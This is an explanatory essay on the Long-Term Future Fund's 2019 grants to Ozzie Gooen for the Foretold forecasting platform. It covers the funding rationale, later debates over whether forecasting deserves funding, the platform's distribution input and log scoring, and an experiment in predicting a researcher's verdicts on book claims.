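# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to Ozzie Gooen for the Foretold forecasting platform

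## The grant and the reasons given for it

In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) granted $70,000 to Ozzie Gooen, a software developer, to build infrastructure for forecasting. The main product was Foretold, an open-source website where people forecast uncertain quantities and later received scores for accuracy. The LTFF is a donor-funded fund within Effective Altruism Funds. Its managers make grants that they expect to improve humanity's long-term prospects, many of them for work on AI safety. Effective altruism (EA), the movement behind the fund, tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good.

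A forecasting platform is a website that collects predictions and tracks their accuracy. Someone posts a question whose answer can be checked later, such as how much money a charity will raise next year. Participants enter forecasts, which the software combines into one, and it scores each participant once the answer is known. Prediction markets do a similar job by having participants trade contracts that pay money if an event happens, with the price serving as the probability. Most forecasting sites in 2019 took yes-or-no questions or fairly simple ranges, but Foretold let forecasters spread probability over all the values a quantity might take.

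Gooen had already built one such tool, Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a probability distribution instead of a single number. A user who is unsure of a cost can type "5 to 20" into a cell, and the results of formulas that use that cell will reflect the uncertainty.

### The two grants

The fund first paid Gooen in November 2018. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report, he received $20,000 for the basic setup and initial testing of an online community of EA forecasters, researchers and data scientists, who would predict things that EA organisations wanted to know. Two example questions were how many Google searches there would be for reinforcement learning in 2020, and how many people the careers charity 80,000 Hours would cause to change their plans that year. In its one-sentence explanation, the fund cited Gooen's experience with Guesstimate,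 a belief that such a project could be very valuable if it worked, and some team members' conversations with him.

That round totaled only $95,500. The next was far larger, partly because the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 after the first application window and the managers reopened applications for two weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists $875,150 in grants to 21 grantees. Gooen's $70,000 grant tied for second largest with one to the forecasting site Metaculus, behind $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.

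The report gives a payout date of 21 March 2019, but this is probably not the day the money reached Gooen. In the version that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted on the EA Forum, under an April title, the grants were still recommendations awaiting due diligence by the Centre for Effective Altruism. That version listed 23 names, with recommended grants totaling $923,150. Two of the grants, worth $48,000 together, later dropped out, and private donors funded both. Gooen's grant went through at the recommended amount.

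Both rounds followed a change of management. According to Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, the fund under Nick Beckstead had given mostly to established organisations and explained little. The new team, which included Oliver Habryka, made more grants, including more speculative ones, and wrote much longer explanations, which is why a detailed rationale for the Gooen grant exists.

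### What Gooen proposed

Gooen described the request as similar to his first one but greater in scope. He wrote that the $20,000 had given him the security to be more ambitious, but that engineers were expensive and he wanted to offer possible hires some security too. He expected to spend most of the money on programming. He said he did not yet know which parts of the work would matter most and wanted to try several before choosing.

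Foretold was already in testing, and its first users had asked for many features it lacked. People at several organisations had told Gooen that no existing system met their needs and that they would use Foretold once it had specific features. He saw the main engineering problem as the number of questions. He wanted the site to handle more than 1,000 active questions at a time, which he thought would take significant new ideas in both the interface and the software behind it.

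The application also covered Ken, a project to help organisations work with structured data, in effect by giving them private versions of Wikidata, the open database of facts that serves Wikipedia. In a recorded 2019 conversation with the LessWrong user Vaniver, Gooen explained how this related to forecasting. Someone might want forecasts of the money and staff of every EA organisation for each of the next ten years. Existing sites stored each question as separate text, so a person would have to write hundreds of them, and nobody could navigate the result. If each organisation is a database entry, the software can treat those questions as one table. Gooen had begun to integrate a library from Ken into Foretold.

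The project was meant to help effective altruists set priorities. Gooen's early measures of success were user activity and upvotes on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, along with feedback from EA researchers. He hoped to set up formal evaluations of many projects later, including his own. The early measures would indicate interest in the tool, but not whether a forecast had changed anyone's priorities.

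In *Introducing Foretold.io*, posted on 16 October 2019, Gooen (2019) reported having raised $90,000 from the fund, which is the total of the two grants. By then he had spent around $25,000, mostly on programming and design.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka wrote the fund's rationale. He worked on LessWrong, had often dealt with Gooen in person and thought well of his judgement, so this is a sympathetic insider's assessment. It is also short, and Habryka said he had not had time to write up his general thoughts on forecasting platforms.

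Habryka thought that people who want to improve the long-term future are confused about what counts as progress and which specific problems need solving. To make progress, he argued, they need a way for many people to work on problems together and document what they have achieved so far. He suspected that better online platforms for this kind of work were an easy gain that few people had pursued, which was why he worked on LessWrong. Gooen worked in the same area, and Habryka thought Guesstimate showed real innovation and very high quality.

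The argument so far would justify a good wiki as much as a forecasting site. To support forecasting in particular, Habryka cited two researchers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had run the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament with volunteers, and Habryka took the results to mean that "a simple prediction platform can outperform major governmental institutions like the CIA". The economist Robin Hanson had shown how prediction markets might help with several problems.

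The CIA comparison needs correcting. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, traces the claim to a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market used by analysts inside the US intelligence community. The project's best method beat the analysts, but it was an algorithm that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. When the project's forecasters used a prediction market too, the two groups performed about equally. A plain average of the forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the analysts.

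Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at the company Good Judgment, replied that the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. They agreed that there are no data comparing "superforecasters", the tournament's top performers, with analysts on the same kind of platform. The lack of such a comparison weakens Habryka's evidence that amateurs on a simple website beat intelligence agencies. But if part of the advantage came from the way the software combined the forecasts, that is some reason to fund people who work on the software.

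Habryka's main worry was that people would not use Foretold. Matt Fallshaw's team at Trike Apps had struggled to attract users to PredictionBook, its site for recording personal predictions. Guesstimate was well made but had also attracted few users and little interest from potential customers in industry. Habryka warned against underestimating how good a product must be before people use it.

Habryka answered that many projects will fail before useful platforms of this kind emerge, so a funder should not conclude too much from the ones that attracted few users. He cited the Good Judgment Project as a site with consistently high participation. That example does little to support funding a new platform, because Gooen said in the conversation with Vaniver that the project had used another firm's software and that its people were mostly political scientists. Its engineering was probably not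 what attracted forecasters. Habryka's last consideration is stronger because it does not depend on users. Gooen was publishing his thinking, and other people could build on it even if Foretold found no audience.

### How far the case concerned AI

The rationale for the grant mentions AI only once, in the name of the AI Alignment Forum, another site that Habryka worked on. The rest is about intellectual progress in general, and Gooen likewise wrote about the priorities of effective altruism as a whole rather than AI in particular.

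The grant's connections to AI are indirect. The 2018 example question about reinforcement learning, a way of training software through rewards, would have roughly gauged interest in one branch of AI. In the April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund also made two other grants for forecasting. Anthony Aguirre received $70,000 to expand Metaculus, which then had about 10,000 registered users and more than 120,000 predictions. He had asked for $150,000, and Habryka did not support the full amount, partly because nobody worked on the site full-time. Jacob L. received $27,000 towards a private platform on which AI safety and policy researchers could consult forecasters of superforecaster quality. Habryka said his reasons for this grant were quite similar to those for the other two. Together the three grants came to $167,000, about 19% of the round's total.

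The people involved also overlapped. Metaculus was helping Jacob L. and Ben Goldhaber set up a private version of its site for questions about AI. Gooen was collaborating with Jacob L. and worked particularly closely with Goldhaber, who ran a project called Parallel Forecast. In *Introducing Foretold.io*, Gooen noted that several AI forecasting efforts had started in the previous few years, and that most of them did research on the subject rather than building technical infrastructure. Foretold could fill that gap without being an AI project itself.

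Gooen also told Vaniver that he had "been dancing around AI" because he could imagine forecasts making the most promising research directions obvious and speeding up AI progress by five years, which he thought could be quite bad. Vaniver was keener on the AI uses and gave an example. At an AI conference, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked for the least impressive thing that people were sure would not happen within two years. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered that no system would reach 90% on the Winograd Schema, a test of common-sense language understanding. A system did so about two and a half years later, so Etzioni was right by a few months. Vaniver thought that discussion of AI would be healthier if more people committed to specific predictions like this.

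A site open to everyone may not be the best place to find such people. Yagudin and technicalities suggested that expertise could help more in complex fields such as machine learning, and that it might be better to look for competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting than for good generalists. They were only 40% confident in this.

### Whether better software was the missing piece

Vaniver's doubts in the 2019 conversation went further than Habryka's. Vaniver pointed out that prediction markets are fairly easy to run, yet organisations had not adopted them in most of the places where enthusiasts wanted them, and argued that this was not for lack of a software engineer. In Vaniver's view, the code had mattered much less to the Good Judgment Project than the decision to hold a tournament and the selection of the best participants. Vaniver also argued that if forecasting were going to catch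 on easily, the crude early sites should already have done so.

Another problem was the limit on what people can usefully forecast. LessWrong's staff might learn to predict how many posts the site would have next year, but Vaniver did not see how this would tell them whether the site was any good. Habryka's reasoning is weak here because he began from confusion about what counts as progress, and a forecasting question works only after someone has decided what to measure. Even a good forecast may go unused. Gooen conceded that many businesses that bought forecasts would get a figure like 87% and have no way to connect it with the rest of their decisions.

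Gooen's best reply to people who described prediction systems as a string of failed projects was that little had been tried, since most of the tools he looked at were basic. He estimated that PredictionBook had taken one or two years of engineering work and Metaculus three to five. A member of the audience described something no site could do at the start of 2019, which was to let four friends who wonder when people will next climb Everest set up a private page in five minutes and record their full distributions. Several EA organisations were already making internal forecasts with makeshift tools, so there was at least some demand. Gooen argued in *Introducing Foretold.io* against joining an existing site to add the features there, writing that it is really hard to join a group and get it to change its priorities dramatically.

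He also said he would have thought much less of the project if one or two other top programming teams had tried these ideas creatively and failed. He thought something in the area would probably prove useful, but that finding the useful parts might well cost too much. Vaniver came to agree with him in part, and to think that EA organisations were a better market than ordinary companies, because their staff were more interested and small improvements in their decisions could affect a lot of money.

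I think Vaniver had the better of the argument about software and Gooen the better of the argument about the grant.

Few people used the early sites, which is evidence that a better one would not attract many users either. But nobody had yet tested a site with private groups and full probability distributions, and $70,000 was a modest price for doing so.

### The later argument over funding forecasting

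The same disagreement came up again in 2024, when much more money was involved. On 19 February, Tereick (2024) announced in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* that Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder than the LTFF, had made forecasting an official focus area. Sceptical comments followed, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with ties to two forecasting groups, posted a critique that Gooen answered.

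Lifland thought effective altruists significantly overrate forecasting as a cause, while the rest of the world underrates it. To Lifland, most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants seemed much less valuable than its AI safety grants, partly because superhuman AI might arrive soon. The platforms Open Philanthropy had funded, including Metaculus, had little publicly visible effect for the money. Lifland wasn't sure they were even worth their users' time, and made an exception mainly for forecasting closely related to AI.

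Gooen agreed that the typical project in the field was not great, but he objected to the comparison with AI safety, which had had more time to mature and attract good people. He also thought that critics were looking for the wrong kind of benefit. He compared forecasting to accounting, which rarely leads to one large, clear decision but helps an organisation steer better. The analogy is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a funder who sees no changed decisions cannot tell whether forecasting helped in less visible ways or did not help at all.

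Gooen and Lifland (2024) continued the discussion in a podcast, *Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?*, and Lifland afterwards identified weak points in the case against forecasting. One was the argument that forecasts have less time to be useful if powerful AI is close, since forecasters would also know more and be closer to the most important decisions. Lifland wrote in the comments on the episode that short timelines count heavily against forecasting other subjects but leave the value of forecasting AI unclear.

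A former number one forecaster on the prediction site Manifold made a harsher criticism in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The writer estimates that EA sources have put nearly $100 million into the field, and finds no demonstrable improvement in decisions as a result. In the writer's view, funders started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to use it on. The writer also argues that if forecasting really worked, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions, but it went to platforms and tooling instead.

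The post also disputes the defence Habryka used in 2019, arguing that funders who back many long shots in the hope of a few great successes must stop when the successes do not come. This is a strong objection to funding a tenth platform, but a weaker one to a $70,000 grant near the start, when a funder could still learn something from a failure. Sempere estimated that 30 to 40% of the LTFF's grants from the two rounds had succeeded, and thought this might be about the right amount of risk for a fund that backs long shots.

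The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received large grants to study forecasting, replied in *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"*. The chief executive wrote that the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and had reached senior US security officials, but that most details are confidential. One public example is a forecasting tournament that helped prompt Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, to call for proposals on better AI benchmarks. The chief executive also admitted being disappointed with experts and superforecasters, who had often underestimated AI progress.

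Nearly all of these examples concern AI, and a commenter under the original post objected that the defence was mostly empty without them. The commenter argued that this kind of forecasting should therefore compete for money with the rest of AI safety and meet a higher standard. Neither Gooen nor Habryka had held Foretold to that standard in 2019.

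## How Foretold worked

Gooen called Foretold a prediction registry, a record of questions, forecasts and outcomes. A user could post a question such as how many millions of dollars a charity would raise the next year. Forecasters answered with probability distributions, which the site combined into a single forecast called the aggregate. When the year was over, someone resolved the question by entering the answer, or cancelled it if, say, the charity had closed.

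### Entering a forecast

A full distribution for the amount the charity would raise shows the forecaster's best guess, how uncertain they are, and the chance of exceeding any given amount. The probability of raising more than $15 million isn't enough to work out the chance of raising more than $20 million, and a single best guess of $10 million doesn't show how far off the forecaster expects to be.

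Foretold's input box was a modified copy of the one in Guesstimate, so a forecaster could type a range such as "5 to 20". Guesstimate's manual page *Input Types* lists three curves a range can represent. One of them, the lognormal, suits a quantity like money raised because it allows only positive values and has a long tail on the right. The typed range covers the middle 90% of that curve's probability. Squiggle, a language Gooen later developed from the same editor, also treats such a range as lognormal.

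If a second forecaster typed "8 to 15", the medians of the two curves would be 10 and about 11, so as single guesses the forecasts would look almost the same. But the first curve gives a 17% chance of more than $15 million and a 5% chance of more than $20 million, while the second gives 5% and less than 0.1%.

### Storing and combining forecasts

Foretold saved each forecast as a cumulative distribution function, a curve that gives the probability that the answer will be at or below each value. For "5 to 20", the curve reaches 5% at 5, 50% at 10 and 95% at 20. The site accepted any such curve, so forecasters weren't limited to standard shapes. Someone who thought the charity would either keep or lose its one big donor could submit a distribution with two peaks.

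The software handled each curve as a list of points. A notebook by Lagerros (2019), who also worked on the scoring, converts typed text into a curve by drawing 10,000 random samples, smoothing them and keeping 1,000 points. Sampling and smoothing left some curves extending below 0% or above 100%, according to *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the detailed report on Foretold's main experiment.

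In that experiment, the aggregate was the plain average of all the forecasters' final forecasts. The two forecasters above give an 83% and a 95% chance that the charity will raise at most $15 million, so their aggregate is 89%. A bot apparently posted this average as if it were another participant. *Bug with Prediction Analysis* (2019), a notebook that scores a real question, takes an "aggregationBot" forecast from the same list as everyone else's. Averaging is one of the simplest methods, and it had done poorly in the Good Judgment Project.

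### The log score

On a yes-or-no question, the log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a quantity like money raised, the score uses probability density instead, because a smooth curve gives any exact value a probability of zero. The density is how steeply the cumulative curve rises at the true answer. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same adaptation.

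The density of a lognormal curve at a value x is

f(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (xσ√(2π))

Here μ is the average of the natural logarithms of the two numbers typed, and σ is the difference between those logarithms divided by 3.29. For "5 to 20", μ is 2.303 and σ is 0.421. For "8 to 15", they are 2.394 and 0.191. The table shows the scores, in base-2 logarithms, if the charity raises $12 million or $20 million.

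| Forecast | Density at 12 | Score if the answer is 12 | Score if the answer is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | 0.072 | −3.8 | −6.4 |
| 8 to 15 | 0.155 | −2.7 | −10.4 |

A one-point difference means one forecaster gave the answer twice the density the other did. (Base 2 fits the experiment report, which equates a score of −0.5 with giving 70% to something that then happens.) The narrower forecast scores higher at $12 million because it concentrated its probability around there, and it would score higher for any total between about $8.5 million and $14.8 million. Outside that range it scores lower, and the gap grows quickly. At $20 million, its density is about one-seventeenth of the wider forecast's.

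The log score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes "5 to 20" but types "8 to 15" to look confident will beat the honest forecast about 47% of the time but score 1.8 points worse on average, because they lose far more on a miss than they gain on a hit.

Forecasters can reduce the penalty for a bad miss by mixing a wide, flat distribution into their forecast. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the companion article on the experiment, mentions this as a possible best practice. If the second forecaster gives a tenth of the weight to a flat distribution from 0 to 50, the score at 12 falls from −2.7 to −2.8, but the score at 20 improves from −10.4 to −8.6. Metaculus now automatically adds a small flat component to everyone's forecast. Foretold left this to the forecaster, and newcomers could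 easily miss it. The team doubled the payments after seeing the experiment's results because the original scheme had been too harsh.

Some questions resolved to a distribution instead of a single number. In the main experiment, this distribution came from an evaluator, a trusted person whose later judgement settled the question. The experiment report describes the scoring only as "a version of the logarithmic scoring rule", but it treats 0 as a perfect score. The density score in the table can exceed 0, because a narrow enough curve can have a density above 1. So the version used for these questions probably measured how far a forecast was from the evaluator's distribution, with 0 for an exact match.

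The software could also take account of when people forecast. Foretold's *Prediction Analysis Library*, which calculated the scores, let organisers average a person's scores over a period, so someone who was right for a month would do better than someone who corrected a bad forecast on the last day.

### Scoring against the aggregate

Raw log scores are hard to compare across questions, because some questions are harder than others and the score depends on the units of the answer. If the charity question had asked for dollars instead of millions of dollars, both forecasters would have scored about 20 points lower, though the gap between them would have been the same.

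Foretold could also score a forecaster relative to the aggregate. *Prediction Analysis Tests* (2019), a notebook for trying out the scoring code, includes a case where a forecaster gives an event a 37.5% chance, the aggregate gives it 27.5%, and the event does not happen. The forecaster's base-2 log score is −0.68 and the aggregate's is −0.46, so the forecaster did about 0.2 points worse.

In the main experiment, forecasters received a base fee plus a bonus proportional to how much they outperformed the aggregate forecast. Copying the aggregate earned no bonus, so forecasters had to add information that the group lacked. Prediction markets work in roughly the same way, since traders profit by moving a wrong price towards the truth.

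Scoring forecasters against the aggregate also gives them a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Suppose the aggregate is "5 to 20", and one forecaster learns of a large pledge to the charity and enters "8 to 15". If the charity raises $12 million, that forecaster beats the aggregate by 1.1 points. If the forecaster mentions the pledge in a comment and half of the others switch to "8 to 15", the aggregate's score improves from −3.8 to −3.1, but the forecaster's lead shrinks to about 0.45, and it disappears if everyone switches.

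The companion article discusses this problem under the heading of overly competitive scoring rules. Giving others tips or pointing out their mistakes hurts one's score in the same way, and participants waste effort by each working out the same things alone. The article notes that the incentive is especially awkward for people who otherwise get on well, such as a company team or a university faculty. These were the kinds of groups that might want a private forecasting site.

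How much harm this did in practice is less clear. Several participants in the experiment wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew the evaluator would see them. But they mostly explained their own reasoning, and the team saw no discussion between them.

Scoring against the aggregate also gives forecasters little reason to correct small errors. If the aggregate gives a dam a 3% chance of failing and a forecaster is sure it will hold, the forecaster earns only 0.04 points for being right, even though the difference between 3% and almost zero could matter a great deal to people downstream. In some Foretold experiments, the organisers tried to address this by paying more for questions they considered important.

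The team planned a new scoring rule that would reward forecasters for helping each other. One idea was to show a comment to a random half of the forecasters and reward its writer according to how much better that half's aggregate forecast did than the other half's. The team also considered releasing comments one at a time to see how much each improved the aggregate, or letting users vote on comments, with more weight given to votes from users with good track records.

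In December 2019 the team hoped to publish details within about a month, but it does not seem to have released such a rule. The closest trace is in *Jacob Lagerros's notebooks*, which lists a February 2020 notebook on equilibria in a two-player prediction game and a Foretold scoring tutorial from that August. Some work on scoring evidently continued, but the titles do not show whether it concerned cooperation.

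### Communities, bots and notebooks

Foretold organised questions into communities, which could be public or private, and people could move their questions between them. Almost all the EA organisations that had told Gooen about their internal forecasts used Google Docs. In *Introducing Foretold.io*, he suggested that the lack of easy private communities was one of the main obstacles.

Foretold's programming interface, which the website also used, let people write software that worked with the platform directly. Users could create bots that received their own scores, so someone with a statistical model could check whether it forecast better than they did. Gooen also hoped that people would use the interface to set up experiments automatically and build dashboards of useful forecasts.

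At least one outside group built on Foretold. Ought, a research organisation that worked on tools for reasoning, released a forecasting library called Ergo, which let users import questions and aggregates from Foretold and Metaculus and build models that connected them, according to Ought's *Introducing Ergo*. Ought's *Source code for ergo.platforms.foretold* shows that a program could fetch up to 500 Foretold questions at a time and submit forecasts of up to 1,000 points each. This is good evidence that the interface worked, but not that it was widely used.

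Foretold also had notebooks, pages that combined text with tables of forecasts. They were for people whose questions fitted into a table, as with the forecasts for EA organisations that Gooen had described to Vaniver. Readers could see related forecasts side by side instead of opening a separate page for each one.

### How it differed from Metaculus

When Gooen announced the beta in October 2019, readers asked how Foretold differed from Metaculus, which already had an active community. He answered in general terms because both sites were changing and he thought a detailed comparison by him could be biased. He believed three features were unique to Foretold: full freedom over the shape of a distribution, communities with their own privacy settings, and the interface with bots.

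Foretold was meant more for trying out different forecasting methods than Metaculus, which Gooen described as something like one optimised workflow for one large list of questions. Anyone could create a private cluster in Foretold, whereas Metaculus set up another instance of its site to create a separate cluster, such as one for finance. Gooen wrote that he was mainly optimising Foretold for experiments and projects with 2 to 100 forecasters. Researchers could also copy the open-source code and run their own version.

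People with access to a Foretold community could see everyone's predictions, whereas Metaculus hid individual predictions. Gooen thought this could be good or bad depending on how people worked. Visible predictions make it easier to learn from others, but they may also pull later forecasters towards earlier predictions, which makes the average less informative than an average of the same number of independent predictions.

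The two sites also scored forecasts differently, though Metaculus has since replaced the system it used then, in November 2023.

Gooen had doubted that an existing group would change its priorities to suit his plans. His doubt is plausible for private communities and experimental scoring, which would have been a distraction for a site built around one public list of questions. But a separate platform had to start without Metaculus's forecasters, and Gooen acknowledged that communities were not a good way to direct people to one central set of valuable questions. He advised anyone interested in Metaculus's questions to forecast them there.

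## What Foretold was used for and what its main experiment found

When Gooen announced the beta in October 2019, he listed four recent uses. Foretold had hosted personal questions from individuals, internal predictions by a group at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a few small forecasting experiments. It was also hosting a tournament in which people predicted the results of the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for effective altruists.

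Gooen gave no number of users or predictions, and he does not appear to have published one since. The little outside evidence suggests light use. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that Foretold had about 20 questions on the outbreak but not very many predictions, while Metaculus had plenty of predictions on its own questions. A later search tool for forecasts included questions only from selected Foretold communities, but every active question from several other sites. Neither piece of evidence covers private communities, which outsiders could not see.

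Foretold prioritized groups and was never a good fit for personal use. When a LessWrong user asked why anyone would choose Foretold or Metaculus over PredictionBook, Gooen replied that quick questions for one's own use conflict with the careful ones a group needs. A group question is messy to change once others have forecast on it.

### Predicting what a researcher will conclude

Foretold's best-documented use was a series of three experiments with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher. On her blog, she checked claims from non-fiction books to judge whether the books were trustworthy. The checks took hours, and Van Nostrand (2019) wrote in *Epistemic Spot Check* that she was only one person. She began working with Foretold and Parallel Forecast, Goldhaber and Lagerros's project, to see whether other people could predict her verdicts.

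If forecasters could predict what a reader would conclude after checking a claim, she could use their forecasts for claims she never had time to check. The forecasters don't know which claims she will check, so they have a reason to try hard on all of them. The team called this amplification.

Two trial rounds came first, and neither went well. In the August *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019), on Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome*, Van Nostrand deliberately varied how specific the questions were, to learn how much ambiguity she could get away with. She concluded that it was "less than I used". She expected to take two minutes to settle whether disease had been a "very high" burden in Roman cities, but ended up with an estimate of 60% to 90%, partly because the question didn't distinguish "high" from "very high".

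While writing up the results, she also found that she had misread one of Harper's claims at least twice. Harper attributed Roman population growth to high fertility rather than falling death rates, but her question reversed the two. Even a perfect prediction of her answer to that question would have given readers no information about whether Harper was right.

The second round covered Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*. In *Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), Van Nostrand published the forecasts for five claims she had not checked, the kind of forecast the method is supposed to supply. She warned that the predictions so far "haven't been very accurate". They were also too wide to be much use. For the claim that new coins almost stopped reaching Britain in the early fifth century, the forecast was a 31.6% to 94% chance that it was correct. The team later noted that forecasters had put about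 a tenth as much effort into these trials as into the main experiment.

### How the main experiment worked

The third book was David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus*, which tries to explain why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. According to *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Van Nostrand chose ten claims, plus one about the reliability of the book as a whole. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's. Another concerned the average French wage as a percentage of the British wage. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate, her prior.

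Most of her answers were distributions between 0% and 100%, which described how confident she expected to be in the claim after ten more hours of research. An answer of 60% to 90% meant that she expected her confidence to end up somewhere in that range. The forecasters had to predict the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of work.

Nineteen people took part in the original run. The team recruited them through a mailing list of people it had met at effective altruism events or on other forecasting platforms. The team considered some of them about as skilled as superforecasters, and others had less experience but were good with numbers. In the invitation, Van Nostrand offered a base fee plus up to $65 a question and said the market would run from 16 to 27 October 2019, although a team member later said that the forecasters had "a few weeks".

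Van Nostrand then had six hours to evaluate eight of the ten claims, drawn at random. Before she started, the team gave her the sources and arguments from the forecasters' comments, without the probabilities and general opinions. After reaching an answer, she could read everything, including the forecasts, and revise her answer, but she did not revise any of them.

After this run, the team repeated a slightly simpler version with crowdworkers from Positly, a website where people do small paid tasks such as surveys. The crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, and the best three could receive a $35 bonus. The write-up does not give the number of crowdworkers. The team had not originally planned this comparison, and it described the project as an "exploration" in which it had given up some rigour to try several ideas quickly. It published the data. The LTFF and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative,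 a charity that supports work on risks to humanity's survival, funded the project.

### The forecasters' accuracy

The aggregate of the 19 forecasters had an average log score of about −0.5, while the crowdworkers' aggregate and Van Nostrand's own priors each scored about −4. The team roughly compared this gap to the difference between assigning a 70% probability and about a 5% probability to something that then happens.

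So the first group did predict Van Nostrand's answers. It also beat the crowdworkers on every question, which is unlikely to be luck even with so few questions. The reason for the gap is much less clear. The crowdworkers spent less effort and did not know that Van Nostrand would be the judge, so they could not read her earlier posts to learn how she thinks. None of them used custom distributions or ones with several peaks to guard against being badly wrong. They probably had another disadvantage, which the team did not list. Van Nostrand had read the first group's evidence before she answered, so if the team scored the crowdworkers against those same answers, it compared them with a group that had helped inform the judge.

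Most of the improvement over Van Nostrand's priors came from the first two forecasts on each question, and later ones added little. The team offered three possible explanations. The person who forecast first on most questions was also one of the best forecasters; averaging two or three distributions may have added most of the uncertainty that the prior lacked; or later forecasters may have stayed too close to the aggregate they could see.

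The second explanation matters most for interpreting the experiment's findings. If a three-minute estimate is too narrow, anyone can improve its log score by widening it, without knowing anything about the Industrial Revolution. But widening cannot be the full explanation, because the crowdworkers' average was also a mixture of many distributions and scored barely better than the prior.

### What the forecasts cost

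The team also worked out whether forecasts were a cheaper way to get information than asking Van Nostrand. It used this ratio:

benefit-cost ratio = (forecasters' gain ÷ Van Nostrand's gain) ÷ (forecasters' cost ÷ Van Nostrand's cost)

The gain is the improvement in score over Van Nostrand's prior, with more weight on important claims. To measure it, the team treated the average of her final distribution as the true answer, then scored her prior, the forecasters' aggregate and her final distribution against it. This favours Van Nostrand, because her final distribution is centred on that answer.

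A dollar spent on the 19 forecasters bought about 72% as much information as a dollar spent on Van Nostrand directly (the companion article also gives 73%). Their forecasts cost 20% more than her research, so they must have supplied around 87% as much information in total. For the crowdworkers the ratio was negative, because their aggregate gave the answer assumed to be true a lower probability than her prior had.

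The cost figure is the least reliable part of this result. It includes an estimate of what the participants' time was worth and of the good they might otherwise have done with it, but excludes the organisers' time. In the comments on *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a team member said that forecasters spent an average of 30 minutes per claim, based on a survey. If all 19 had spent that long on a claim, they would have taken nine and a half hours to reproduce about 45 minutes of her work. The cost could still be only 20% above hers if many of them skipped claims, or if the model valued their time at far less than hers.

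If cost is proportional to the number of forecasters, however, three would have cost about a fifth as much as Van Nostrand, and the ratio would have been well above 1 even if they had provided only half as much information as she did. But the early forecasters included one of the best, and an organiser who hires three people cannot count on that.

The team argued that the method could be worth paying for even with a ratio below 1, and it had not set out to show that the method was cheap. Forecasters can work in parallel and cover many more questions in a week than one researcher could. Their notes can also speed up the evaluator, and Van Nostrand informally estimated that they saved her between zero and one hour per question. For a list of hundreds of claims, forecasts could serve as a first pass that settles the easy ones and marks the hard ones for an expert, and they would be good value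 even if they were a tenth as good, provided they cost a hundredth as much.

The experiment did not test this kind of scaling, since Van Nostrand checked eight of the ten claims. With 100 claims and the same eight checks, each forecast would have an 8% chance of counting instead of 80%. The bonus on a checked claim would have to be ten times as large to keep the forecasters' expected pay per claim the same, and the team acknowledged that rewards would have to grow in this way. The method therefore saves the evaluator's time but does not make forecasts cheaper. At the measured cost, it is worth using only when it is impossible to buy more of the evaluator's time. A team member made a similar point in a reply, writing that Van Nostrand's time was fairly inexpensive compared with that of other people they might want to use.

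One reader asked what made the scheme amplification "in more than a trivial sense". Someone with 100 questions could hire ten people to research ten each and pay them by the quality of their work. That would also reward clear explanations, which Foretold's scoring could not do. The team replied that a visible aggregate lets forecasters learn from and compete with one another, and that a standardised process is easier to improve. Both claims are reasonable, but nobody compared the scheme with ordinary hiring. Another commenter doubted that the forecasters were any easier to replace than Van Nostrand if they were all generalist researchers too.

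### How much the result can bear

The results come from eight evaluations by one person. The team plotted 95% confidence intervals for the two groups' average scores, and the intervals overlapped for roughly 80% to 90% of the experiment. They are wide mainly because there were so few questions, so they are little evidence against the finding that the first group did better on those questions. But they do mean that the first group's average of −0.5 is a poor guide to how it would do on the next book.

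A more serious problem is that Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments. A forecaster who found a good source could base a forecast on it and also show it to Van Nostrand, making agreement likely even if neither would have reached that view alone. Removing the forecasters' opinions from the comments helped only a little. One forecaster wrote that the claim about Britain's legal climate seemed more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarch and strengthened merchants. Van Nostrand saw this argument without the forecaster's conclusion. The team recognised the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy and proposed a later test on questions with known answers, in which the evaluator would not see the comments.

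A commenter on the companion article raised a related worry about shared bias. If people near effective altruism tend to doubt conventional wisdom on some subject, and Van Nostrand does too, the forecasters will match her and both will be wrong. The team replied by conceding that the method might still be several steps from the truth, but argued that it gets closer than most other methods do.

The team checked whether Van Nostrand answered consistently. She spent three more hours on each of two claims drawn at random, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. The team found her "highly consistent and reliable". But Van Nostrand wrote in *Epistemic Spot Check* that the draw had been unlucky, because the two questions chosen stood to gain least from extra time. Both were fairly strict factual questions with limited material to read. Rereading her notes was an even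 easier test, since it showed only that she turned the same evidence into similar numbers, not that the evidence was right.

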